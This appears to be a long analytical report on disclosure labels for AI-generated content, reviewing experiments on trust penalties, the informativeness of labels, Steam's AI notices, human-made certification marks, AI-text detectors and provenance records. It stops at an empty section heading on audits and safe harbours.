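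The reasons for readers' distrust also affect whether the penalty will last. As AI use becomes normal, the distrust that comes from finding it odd should fade, but doubts about effort and sincerity could last much longer. Schilke and Reimann do not know whether the penalty will fade overall.

In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, a summary of their research, Schilke and Reimann report that being found out using AI without disclosing it damages trust even more than disclosure does. Disclosure is therefore safer for someone who expects to be caught, but someone who doesn't has a reason to stay silent.

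The size and even the direction of the penalty may depend on the kind of work. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites studies that found similar penalties in news, while an advertising study found effects in both directions. For art, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when researchers presented them as AI-generated. People seem to value the human work itself, since a painting contains no factual claims that AI could get wrong.

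### The label and the AI's actual contribution

Most of these experiments changed the label and kept the content the same. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) instead changed the content, and showed people AI-altered posts without a label. The AI's involvement made no significant difference to trust, because readers could not see it and had no label to react to.

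But some AI edits could make a post seem more credible because the model added new material. Readers couldn't tell where that material came from, and nobody had verified it. A model that only restyles existing sentences creates less of that risk. This supports a threshold that separates polishing from adding content, even when a person wrote the first version. Amazon's rule wouldn't cover a writer who asked a model to "improve" a finished article and accepted three new facts.

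### Graded and detailed wording

Experiments so far only partly support the idea that a more exact statement would help readers if a plain "AI-generated" label misleads them about assisted work.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one. Trust and subscriptions were about the same with the one-line disclosure as with none, but the detailed disclosure reduced both. About two-thirds of participants still preferred the detailed version, and most of the others wanted the details available on request. According to *Unspectacular Feed*, the detailed notices covered human oversight and accountability as well as AI use, and they led readers to check sources more often.

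The experiment had only 40 participants, so its finding that a one-line disclosure didn't lower trust could easily be due to chance. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, since a reader who learns that AI drafted an article and then checks its sources is using the disclosure as intended. But it would be bad if the length of the notice alone made ordinary AI help look alarming.

In creative writing, emphasising the human's part may not be enough to offset the penalty for disclosing AI use. *The authenticity penalty*, a trade article, quotes the researcher Manav Raj and colleagues, who call this penalty "remarkably persistent". It held across different kinds of writing and despite several attempts to reduce it, including emphasis on human collaboration. In journalism, *More Human or More AI?* (2026) offers more hope that showing human and AI contributions side by side can stop readers from assuming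 that AI worked alone.

The clearest test of a finer scale used AI models that review scientific papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) gave them papers with different statements about AI use and compared the ratings with those given when the statement was that no AI had been used. The reviewers did not significantly penalise AI help with writing, code or research. There was some evidence that they penalised papers by an AI research agent or an AI author. Models may not react as human reviewers do, but conferences are starting to use AI reviews, so authors now have to consider how both kinds of reviewer might respond to a disclosure.

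### Which thresholds the experiments favour

The headline experiment is strong evidence against requiring one standard label for any use of AI. The same label would appear on a report whose commas AI had corrected and on one it had written entirely, and readers would tend to assume that AI had written both. A process test works better with a higher threshold. Altay and Gilardi's readers became sceptical only when AI had written the whole article, which puts the threshold above Amazon's, where a heavily revised AI draft still counts as AI-generated. However, the same readers thought that lesser uses deserved a label too. A lower threshold could still work if people stated in the disclosure what the AI had done.

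The results favour an outcome test for deception. The label "Manipulated" reduced belief in misleading images more than "AI-generated" did, and on false headlines the label "False" worked far better than an AI label. A publisher who knows that a picture will mislead people should tell them what is wrong with it, because its origin alone is a weak clue.

The trust penalty is harder to interpret because disclosure affects whom people trust, so even AI proofreading could count as material. But an outcome test requires disclosure only if silence would also mislead people, and readers who assume that most writers use a grammar checker aren't misled when a writer doesn't mention one. People are more likely to be misled when the creator of a personal essay or a painting doesn't mention using AI.

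Readers' reactions support the responsibility test least. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, mentioning human review did not restore trust, and *More Human or More AI?* notes that readers want to know about AI use even when the AI Act exempts an article because someone reviewed it. The exemption can still be right, because review can remove errors even if it doesn't reassure readers, and a label that says only "AI-generated" on a carefully checked article would make them doubt accurate reporting.

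None of these experiments tested a label stating simply that nobody had checked the text, though that label would best suit the AI Act's duty on text. The labels they used told readers that AI had written the text or that it might mislead them.

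## What a label tells people when most work involves AI

In the labelling experiments, a label distinguished some posts or articles from the rest. If most work involves AI, readers learn little from a label for any AI use, because they could usually have guessed that it would be there.

### How much information a yes-or-no label carries

Information theory measures this in bits. Learning that something with probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits, so a surprising fact carries more information than an expected one. If a share p of all work carries a label, the average information from checking for it is

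H = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

Suppose 90% of articles carry the label. A reader who finds it gets only 0.15 bits. A reader who finds none gets 3.32 bits, but that happens with one article in ten. The average is

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits.

A label provides the most information, an average of 1 bit per work, when half of all work carries it. When 99% of work carries it, the average is 0.08 bits. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025 had AI help, so a label for any AI use would have provided an average of about 0.50 bits per paper if every author had complied.

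A label on 1% of work also averages 0.08 bits. That figure measures only how well the label sorts work into two groups, so the label may still matter a great deal to the few people who come across it.

### When a label stops being a sign of deception

Many readers treat an AI label as a warning. How far they are right depends on how much of the labelled work misleads people, which has a ceiling:

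share of labelled work that misleads ≤ (share of all work that misleads) / (share of all work with a label).

The ceiling applies because the amount of misleading work that is labelled can't exceed the total amount of misleading work, which the table assumes is 2% of all work.

| Work with a label | Average information | Labelled work that misleads, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 40% |
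| 50% | 1 bit | 4% |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 2.5% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 2.02% |

The label best separates AI work from the rest when half of all work carries it. Even then, at least 96% of labelled work is honest, so a reader who distrusted all of it would nearly always be wrong. When 80% of work carries the label, the dishonest share of labelled work is at most barely above the 2% that a reader would expect with no label.

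The true share is probably below the ceiling, because the ceiling assumes that every misleading work is labeled. Someone who fakes a photograph to deceive people has good reason not to label it.

Labelling less work doesn't automatically help. If a rule covered 5% of work but chose it without regard to deception, 2% of the labelled work would still mislead people. For that share to approach 40%, the rule would have to leave out honest work while covering the misleading work.

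### Work without a label

Readers also draw conclusions from a missing label. Suppose 80 of every 100 articles involve enough AI to meet the threshold, but only a quarter of those carry a label. Then 20 articles are labelled and 80 are not, and 60 of those 80 also meet the threshold. A reader who assumed that an unlabelled article fell below the threshold would be wrong three times out of four.

Better compliance would help. If 90% of the qualifying articles carried labels, only 8 of the 28 unlabelled articles (29%) would have met the threshold. A higher threshold would also help. If only 20 articles in 100 met it and still only a quarter of those carried labels, 15 of the 95 unlabelled articles (16%) would have met it. But readers would need to know the higher threshold, since an unlabelled article could still contain a lot of minor AI help.

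Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether labels on some pictures make people trust unlabeled ones more. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with pictures that AI had generated or altered. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three randomly chosen AI pictures, "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had happened.

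Both labels lowered belief in the pictures that carried them, by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. The effects may be similar because the text under the "Misleading" label also mentioned AI. Belief in unlabelled pictures rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. The rise was clearer for real photographs than for unlabelled AI pictures, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of this rise may therefore have been harmless or even useful, although the study was too small to settle this. The participants were also young, with an average age of 31, and unusually skilled with the internet.

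A small effect on unlabelled work can still matter if most fakes have no label. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered belief by 0.091 and exposure to labels raised belief in unlabelled pictures by 0.019. If those effects stayed constant, labelling would reduce total belief in fakes only if it reached more than

0.019 / (0.091 + 0.019) ≈ 17%

of them. With the smaller estimate for AI pictures alone, 0.011, the break-even point is 11%. The effects probably wouldn't stay constant, since people may trust unlabelled pictures more when labels are common, but a system that misses nearly all fakes could plausibly do more harm than good.

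Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, asked about the claim in a post instead of the picture. Their 1,354 participants, half from the US and half from the EU, judged 24 posts. Half the posts had human-made images, split evenly between true and false claims, and the other half had AI images with either true or false claims. One group saw no labels, and another saw labels on all the AI images and no others. For the last group, a third of the posts were mislabeled, with either no label on an AI image or an AI label on a human-made one.

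People who saw labels correctly rejected 84.9% of the false claims with AI images, compared with 82.1% for people who saw no labels. But they were less willing to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

The result for human-made images seriously weakens the case for AI labels as a defence against misinformation. A genuine photograph with a false caption, the last of the seven test cases, correctly has no AI label. In this experiment, labels elsewhere in the feed made people more likely to believe posts of that kind. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may have taken a missing label as a sign that a post was true, or may have focused so much on spotting AI that they overlooked older forms of deception.

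Labelling mistakes mattered mainly for AI images. People in the group with mistakes believed more of the claims that came with AI images, both true and false, than people who saw correct labels. They kept relying on the labels even though a third were wrong. Of the 897 people in the two labelled groups, 301 said a missing label on an AI image was the worse mistake, 156 said a false label on a human-made one was worse, and 426 said they were equally bad.

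### The dispute over Steam's AI notices

On the Steam game store, AI notices appeared on 1.7% of games released in January 2024, when Valve introduced the rule, and on 49.9% of those released in October 2026. These figures come from a community analysis of 63,600 releases, reported in CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026). GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* gives yearly figures of 11.2% for 2024, 20.1% for 2025 and 41.0% for 2026 so far.

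Tim Sweeney argued that the notice makes no sense because nearly all games will involve AI. He was replying to Matt Workman, a cinematographer and motion-capture specialist who wanted shops to drop it. Workman complained that Valve's rule was so broad that it covered anyone who used Gmail, Slack or Microsoft Office, according to GamesRadar+'s *Valve artist says that's "like saying food products shouldn't have their ingredients list"*. Ayi Sánchez, the Valve artist in the title, replied that customers should be able to decide what to buy based on its content. Workman answered that badly labelled food, unlike art, can damage people's health.

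Health is only one reason for listing ingredients, since vegetarians also use the lists to avoid meat. But Sánchez's comparison supports a detailed notice better than a bare one, because an ingredients list names what is in the tin. A shopper would learn little from a label that said only "contains additives".

An older version of Valve's *Content Survey* asked about any art, code or sound that developers had made with the help of AI tools. The January 2026 wording left out coding assistants and similar tools. According to Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules*, it still covers AI content in a game, on its store page and in its marketing, as well as anything AI generates while someone is playing.

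The change addressed most of Workman's objection and probably kept the notice useful for longer. Developers now leave so much of their code to AI agents that a rule covering code could soon have put the notice on almost every new game. Even under the narrower rule, the share of games with a notice doubled between 2025 and 2026, either because more games contained AI content or because more developers declared it.

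Sweeney's prediction doesn't describe Steam yet, though it may still come true. The notice provided about 0.12 bits of information in January 2024 and almost exactly 1 bit in October 2026, when about half of new games carried it, the most even split so far. If 90% of new games carried the notice, it would provide less than half as much information as it did in October 2026.

By June 2026 Sweeney was also arguing that the notice ruins a game's chances by attracting people who want it to fail. Windows Central cites research by Ross Burton of Game Oracle that gives this some support. He found that established studios with a good record sold 40% to 60% less when they used AI. The notice may not be the whole cause, because a studio that relied on AI art may also have made a less attractive game.

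But if the notice did cause much of the drop, that is evidence that AI use is material to buyers, which is a reason to tell them under an outcome test. The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026) quotes the developer Mike Bithell, who called the case for less-informed customers "a wild stance". Sweeney's two arguments are also hard to reconcile. A notice on nearly every game could hardly put one game at a disadvantage to its rivals. The notice hurts a game most when many competitors don't carry it, which is also when it gives buyers the most information.

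Buyers can't rely on the notice to avoid bad games. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* (2026) criticizes the flood of low-effort AI games that hardly anyone plays, but reports that the notice also appears on big releases such as *Arc Raiders* and *NBA 2K27*.

### How audiences' assumptions change

As a practice spreads, people read about it, use it themselves and stop assuming that AI had no part in the work. An outcome test may then no longer require disclosure, but a process test still would.

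People may also stop caring. PC Gamer's *Major industry survey* quotes a games worker who expected players to lose interest soon, and developers to stop disclosing AI use once that happened.

A disclosure rule can slow the change. Steam buyers know that Valve requires a notice, so they can reasonably assume that a game without one contains no AI art. The Epic Games Store had no comparable notice in November 2025, according to The Dispute Index, so buyers there had no reason to infer anything from a missing notice. Undisclosed AI use is therefore more misleading on Steam than on Epic's store, and will remain so as long as buyers trust Valve's rule.

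The main objection to letting the duty lapse is that assumptions may lag behind practice, and may do so more in some groups than others. Suppose 70% of a picture book's buyers follow the news about AI, and only a tenth of them assume that a person drew the pictures. The other 30% don't follow it, and eight in ten of them make that assumption. Altogether,

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31,

so 31% of buyers still assume a human artist, and most of them belong to the smaller group. If half of them care, silence materially misleads about 15% of all buyers. A publisher whose friends and colleagues all use AI could easily think that everybody knows.

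Surveys suggest that experiences of AI vary widely even within one industry. In GamesIndustry.biz's 2026 survey of 826 games workers, reported by PC Gamer, 66.1% said their studio didn't use generative AI. In a 2025 survey for the Game Developers Conference, 52% said they worked at companies that used it, according to Video Games Chronicle. The first survey leaned towards small studios, and the questions differed, but players can't be expected to know how common AI is if developers' answers vary this much.

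Of the same 826 workers, 88.4% wanted Valve to make developers declare generative AI. Almost half (48.7%) disagreed with limiting the declaration to content that players consume, while 32.1% agreed. These workers make games, and many compete with studios that use AI, so their answers are poor evidence of what players want.

Evidence about the public supports the same conclusion but is no more precise. Of the people who saw labels in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% wanted them on real platforms. They had just spent ten minutes looking for false claims, which probably made labels seem more useful. In focus groups with 18 other people, most said AI labels had played no significant part in their life online, and some had never heard of them. That suggests many people would not notice a missing label, let alone draw a conclusion from its absence.

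None of these surveys asked what people assume when a work has no label. To find out, a researcher could show people an unlabelled picture book, ask who they think drew it, and then ask whether a different answer would change their decision to buy it. Publishers would need to repeat the survey every year or two, because the answers would go out of date.

### Graded labels

A label with several levels can stay informative after a yes-or-no label has stopped being so. Suppose 90% of work involves AI, and a graded label divides it equally between light, moderate and heavy use. Each level then covers 30% of all work, and the average information is

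3 × 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.9 bits,

four times as much as the 0.47 bits from the yes-or-no label.

On Steam, a single label covers many different uses of AI. Developers describe their AI use in their own words, and We Love It's *AI Disclosures* sorted the notices on 18,364 released games into categories. About 66% mentioned two-dimensional images, 17% music, 17% translation, 14% code and 10% voices, with many games in more than one category. These descriptions can help a player who objects to AI voices but not to AI translation, while the heading "AI Generated Content Disclosure" alone wouldn't. In the GamesIndustry.biz survey, 51.9% preferred a checklist of categories like these, 28.4% a simple yes or no, and 13.7% a full account.

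The extra information helps only if developers choose the right level and readers notice the difference. Pawelczyk and colleagues think people in their experiment treated both labels as a general signal to be careful, without considering what each one meant. Some people in the focus groups proposed separate labels for generated and edited images, but one worried this would make the system too complicated. A checklist seems safer than a scale from light to heavy, because readers can understand "AI voices" without the explanation that "moderate use" needs.

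### Labels only where the stakes are high

Another remedy is to label only work that could do serious harm if people misunderstood it, such as realistic pictures of politicians or advice about medicines. This keeps labels rare. It also raises the share of labelled work that deserves suspicion, if misleading work is concentrated in those areas.

People in the focus groups considered this but mostly gave it up because they couldn't agree on what counted as high stakes. One participant gave the example of an AI picture of a cat jumping off a roof, which a child might try to copy. Most concluded that every AI-generated image should have a label. They found it harder to decide about edited pictures. A few saw no need to label filters and background improvements, while others wanted a label for any AI edit because changing a few pixels can change what a picture means.

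Their rule would be simpler to follow, but it would again put a label on nearly everything. The experiments on unlabelled work support the stronger objection to a high-stakes rule. If only political pictures need labels, people may mistake an unlabelled AI picture of a flood or a celebrity for a real one. A platform could reduce this risk with a specific label, such as "AI-generated political image", because its absence would suggest less about other pictures.

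### Certifying human-made work

If most work involves AI, it may be easier to label the work that doesn't. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. It allows minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling and grammar. Without that allowance, many authors who wrote every sentence themselves could not use the mark. But the Guild still has to set a threshold, because it must decide which uses are minor.

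In theory, a human-made mark on 10% of work gives the same information as an AI label on the other 90%. In practice, they differ because makers who qualify for a human-made mark usually want to use it, as with the union labels that Kysar mentions. Suppose 20% of books qualify and half of those carry the mark. Of the 90% of books without it, eight in nine involved more than minor AI use, so a reader who assumes that an unmarked book involved AI will usually be right.

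However, even a little cheating would make the mark much less reliable, because far more books don't qualify for it than do. If just 5% of the books that don't qualify carried it anyway, they would make up 4% of all books, alongside the 10% that carried it honestly. Only 71% of marked books (10 out of 14) would deserve it.

A mark of this kind has a firmer basis on photographs and videos than on books, because a camera can supply a record of where the work came from. YouTube shows the notice "Captured with a camera" on a video if its provenance record confirms this, so the notice doesn't rest on the maker's word alone.

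Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing "Human-made" labels alongside AI labels, to see whether they stop people from putting extra trust in unlabelled pictures. In an earlier fact-checking experiment they cite, adding a "Verified" label to some headlines stopped people from putting extra trust in the unlabelled ones. But unlike "Verified", "Human-made" is not a judgement about truth. The genuine photograph with the false caption would qualify for a "Human-made" label, and some readers would probably trust the caption more because of it.

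## Whether AI disclosure rules can be checked

AI notices and human-made marks are useful only if makers tell the truth. Several research teams have checked whether they do by comparing the estimated number of works that involved AI with the number that disclosed it. All of them found a large gap, but part of it comes from errors in the estimates and from AI use that makers didn't have to disclose.

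### How often people disclose

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which labelled 9.1% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated. The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed AI use.

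False alarms explain very little of this gap, because Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT. Exemptions could explain more. Pangram labelled 43% of the flagged articles "mixed", and that label does not show what the AI did. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public AI policy, so most of the writers who didn't disclose AI use broke no published rule. But much of the AI use probably went beyond harmless polishing. In a separate check, 41 of 100 articles labelled AI-generated contained errors such as invented quotes or wrong statistics, compared with 5 of 100 labelled human-written. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, which benefits if people think undisclosed AI use is common.

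In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had an AI policy, and nearly all of these policies required disclosure. They searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing. They also estimated actual use by fitting a statistical model to the wording of large groups of papers. In early 2025, estimated use was about 40 times the disclosure rate.

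Their method cannot distinguish drafting from the light polishing that many journals exempt. They also looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements, though some journals collect them in a cover letter or just before the references. Editors interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* complained that authors often put disclosures in the wrong place. Still, exempt uses and misplaced disclosures would have to account for 39 of every 40 cases to explain the whole gap between AI use and disclosure.

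Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, studied one journal with a disclosure policy, JAMA Network Open. The detector Originality.AI flagged 195 of 7,251 articles, six of which carried a disclosure of AI writing help. It missed nine of the 15 articles that carried such a disclosure, perhaps because AI had written too little of them. It also flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before chatbots became popular. If it wrongly flagged 1% of all the articles, false alarms would account for about 73 of the 195.

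Estimates of undisclosed AI use can depend heavily on the detector. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* discusses a study that reported AI use in 90% of orthopaedic articles and disclosure in 1%, and suggests that an oversensitive detector and unclear rules explain part of the difference.

### What happens when a form asks

Authors disclose more when a publisher gives them a specific place to do it. According to *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), 3.7% of engineering articles in 2025 had a disclosure statement, up from 1.1% in 2024. Most of the statements came from Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration.

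Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found much higher disclosure rates at two computer science conferences. ICLR 2026 encouraged authors to add a section on AI use, and 64% of its 19,525 submissions had a disclosure. At EMNLP 2025, where authors could use a checklist, 40% of accepted papers had one. Computer scientists may be more open about AI, so the form probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

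Many of these disclosures contain little information. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions by different authors. Pangram classified the statement as AI-generated. Of all ICLR disclosures, 96.5% mentioned editing the text and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. But the 109 researchers Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed considered disclosure most necessary for synthetic data and rarely necessary for editing.

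Even a compulsory form doesn't guarantee an answer. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a British business school where 74% of students left the mandatory AI declaration on their coursework blank. A teacher can spot a blank declaration without a detector, but a false one is much harder to catch.

### Why text has no camera original

World Press Photo's analysts can compare a published picture with the camera's file, but a finished paragraph has no comparable original to check it against. The text is the same whether the writer composed it or copied it from a chatbot, and a dishonest writer can produce a "first draft" afterwards. A detector can only estimate whether the text resembles what people or models usually write.

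Recent experiments show that AI ideas can be detected even when a person writes the words, as with the borrowed thesis in the fifth of the seven test cases. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, trained a detector on outlines of documents, so that it had to judge content and structure instead of wording. They then had 17 computer science students and academics write 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories, without seeing the originals. IdeaLens flagged 68% of these stories as having AI ideas, while Pangram, which judges wording, flagged 8%.

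General-purpose models can also do this. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI ideas in 98% of stories of this kind, though other leading models recognised them in only 30% to 80%.

The people in this experiment followed a complete AI plot. Someone who takes one sentence from a model, then finds the evidence and plans the argument alone, leaves much less for a detector to recognise, and neither team tested that case. An editor who wants to know where a report's thesis came from still has to ask the writer.

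### What detectors can tell about mixed text

The best detectors now make very few mistakes on text that is entirely human or entirely AI-generated. Desai and colleagues tested the detector Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English documents written by people, and it flagged none. It caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. It is weaker in other languages. Visokay and colleagues found that the previous version caught 71% of non-English AI text.

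Most disclosure rules depend on cases in between, where the evidence is much less reassuring. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, had models polish old peer reviews without changing their content. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested abstracts that AI had edited within journal guidelines. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested abstracts that AI had rewritten. All three studies used some version of Pangram.

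| Text | Share that Pangram flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Human review, polished by AI | 3.1% | Saha and colleagues |
| Human essay, minor AI corrections | 54.6% | Rajendhran and colleagues |
| Human abstract, edited by AI within guidelines | 64–80% | *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* |
| Abstract rewritten by AI | 55–74%, depending on the field | *Large Language Model Turnover* |
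| Human story from an AI outline | 8% | Rajendhran and colleagues |

The figures vary so much partly because the researchers counted different labels as AI use. Saha and colleagues counted a review only if Pangram labelled it "AI", while the study of rewritten abstracts counted any label except fully human. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that false alarms became much more common when "mixed" labels counted as AI use.

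Definitions of AI-assisted text also differ. Desai and colleagues classify texts in their data as AI prose even when AI changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text "AI-assisted" only when the editing exceeds a certain amount. An editor who uses Pangram to enforce a disclosure rule therefore adopts the company's threshold, which may not match the publication's own.

Newer tools give more detail. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates AI editing word by word, then combines how much of the text AI edited with how heavily. It can distinguish one rewritten paragraph from light changes throughout, even if the total amount of editing is the same. But it cannot show whether the changes needed disclosure, because a heavy rewrite might leave every claim intact and adding a single word, such as "not", might reverse one.

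A detector can also classify the same sentence differently when the text around it changes, as happened in trials described in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026). Pangram also rated one article 93% human, although the article openly attributed many passages to ChatGPT. These few examples don't establish an error rate, but they are a good reason not to accuse someone over one highlighted sentence.

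### When a flag becomes an accusation

Even a small error rate in an AI detector matters when permitted AI use is common. Suppose a conference lets reviewers polish their reviews with AI but not generate them. Of 1,000 reviews, 50 are AI-generated, 600 are polished and 350 involve no AI. At the rates Saha and colleagues measured, the detector Pangram would label about 49 of the AI-generated reviews and 19 of the polished ones as "AI". More than a quarter of the flagged reviews (19 of 68) would be from reviewers who followed the rules.

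Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% error rate would produce 2,250 wrongful accusations of misconduct among the 75,000 reviews at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. This estimate is too high unless reviewers polished every review with AI, because Pangram, an AI detector, flagged none of the unpolished reviews. But even a few hundred wrongful accusations would do serious harm.

The position-paper track at NeurIPS 2026 rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, for substantial AI use. According to Saha and colleagues, the organisers divided each paper into passages of about 100 words and counted how many the detector Pangram flagged as AI-generated. The strictest cut-off was half the passages flagged. The organisers also considered the authors' declarations of AI use and looked for suspicious submission patterns.

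This is better evidence than a single flag. If authors used AI only to polish an 8,000-word paper, and Pangram wrongly flagged 3% of passages independently, it would flag two or three of the paper's 80 passages. It would almost never flag 40 by chance. However, the errors may not be independent, because an author's style could trigger the detector throughout a paper. The organisers were also punishing authors for how much they used AI, as well as for failing to disclose it.

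In August 2025, Wired retracted an article by a freelance writer, "Margaux Blanchard", although by the magazine's account two AI detectors had rated the text as probably human. The editors had become suspicious because the writer couldn't supply normal payment details, and they concluded from the story's details and further correspondence that AI had fabricated it. Checking the facts worked because the story was made up, so it would not have exposed an accurate article written by AI.

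An accusation can also spread before anyone has good evidence. In May 2026 critics accused an author in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and people mocked the magazine. The organisers cleared the author, whose story later won the overall prize. Desai and colleagues argue that Granta asked only a few months too early, because models have since become good at detecting AI writing. Even so, a model's assessment of the prose should be enough to start an inquiry but not to decide it.

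Using a general-purpose model as a detector also creates a privacy problem. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews, using only their text. An editor who asks a model whether an anonymous review involved AI could easily find out who wrote it.

### Recording a photograph's history

The alternative is to keep a record while making the work. Campbell wanted such a record for news photographs and called it an "open digital audit trail". Photographers would supply evidence before publication instead of leaving analysts to look for tampering afterwards. Forensic software could show whether a file came straight from a camera, but nearly every professional picture had gone through editing software. The forensic software couldn't distinguish legitimate edits from illegitimate ones, because photographers use the same tools for both.

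Campbell suggested building on the editing logs that Photoshop and Lightroom could already keep. Those logs were not secure, so he also wanted an unmodified copy.

Content Credentials, a type of provenance record, make such a log harder to alter. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The process has three main steps:

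1. A camera or program lists facts about the file, such as the device, the time and any edits, including the use of generative AI.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture.
3. It signs the list and the hash with a secret key. A certificate identifies the owner of the key, usually the company that made the device or program, or a publisher.

Each later program can add its own signed entry. If someone changes the picture without adding one, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, but the record may have been false from the start.

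The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't include it, and many websites remove it when they process an upload. The picture then looks like any other without credentials, so checking it raises no warning. Some companies add an invisible watermark that points to a stored copy of the record, but this helps only if the watermark survives and someone looks for it. As long as most pictures have no credentials, a missing record is not evidence of AI use or deception.

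Leica sold the first camera with Content Credentials in 2023. Sony, Nikon and Canon have since offered them on some professional models, and Google built them into its Pixel 10 phones in 2025. *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* (Leibowicz, 2024) lists LinkedIn, Adobe and the BBC among the organisations that had adopted Content Credentials.

Cameras can sign false records. In 2025 a photographer used the multiple-exposure function on a Nikon Z6III to make it sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon revoked its certificates. Campbell described a simpler trick, in which someone displays an altered picture on a high-resolution screen and photographs the screen. The record that the camera took that photograph would be accurate, even though the picture on the screen had been altered.

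Credentials could help show that the photograph's caption is false if the camera signed the date and location, but the photographer may have turned location off for safety.

### Drafting histories for text

Writers can keep a similar record. Google Docs stores earlier versions of a document, and Grammarly can track which passages a writer typed, pasted or generated with AI. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* notes that some universities, including Toronto, ask students for an appendix of prompts and outputs. Russell and colleagues recommend that reporters log their AI use as they write.

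A drafting history is good evidence of ordinary work but weaker evidence of misconduct. Hours of false starts and rearranged paragraphs are tedious to fake, although a program could imitate them. But a writer who pastes in 600 words at once may have written them in another program, and one who copies a chatbot's answer by hand leaves a history that shows only typing. The history also won't show that a thesis came from a chatbot conversation in another window.

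Checking a document's edit history can seriously intrude on privacy. Drafts may contain a confidential source's name, a patient's details or an accusation that the writer rightly deleted. Timestamps show when someone works and how slowly, which a person with a disability may not want to share. A publisher could reduce the intrusion by letting writers keep their own histories and asking for the relevant part only if a dispute arises.

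In August 2026 Pangram rated a Wall Street Journal opinion article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI". Paul Gigot, who edits the newspaper's opinion pages, defended the article as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion and original argument. Rajendhran and colleagues point out that Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process. Their own detector classified the ideas as AI-generated, but that is only a prediction. Druckenmiller's chat logs could have shown much more directly who supplied the argument.

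### Who pays for honesty

Schilke and Reimann found in experiments that people who disclose AI use are trusted less. Few people who stay silent face any consequence. Matsubara adds that authors may fear reviewers will give a well-written manuscript a lower score if they disclose AI help with it. Writing the statement also takes effort, and *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) notes that authors worry about how the statement will make their AI use look.

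Suppose disclosure costs a writer an amount *c*, being caught costs *L*, and the chance of being caught is *p*. A writer who considers only these costs will disclose if

*pL* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*.

If being caught hiding AI use is three times as bad for someone as disclosing it, the chance of being caught must exceed one in three for disclosure to be in their interest. If the chance is only one in a hundred, being caught must be more than 100 times as bad. Many people disclose anyway because they think it is right, and so accept a disadvantage that their less honest colleagues avoid.

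Detectors can miss disguised AI text and still flag writers who followed the rules. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, software that disguises AI text reduced detection of AI rewrites to below 4%, while permitted editing often triggered a flag. Disguise worked far less well on peer reviews in a study by Saha and colleagues, where the detector Pangram still labelled 92.8% of disguised AI reviews as "AI" or "mixed". Even so, someone who sets out to deceive can test a text on a detector and keep changing it until it passes, which an honest writer has no reason to do.

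### Audits, false statements and safe harbours

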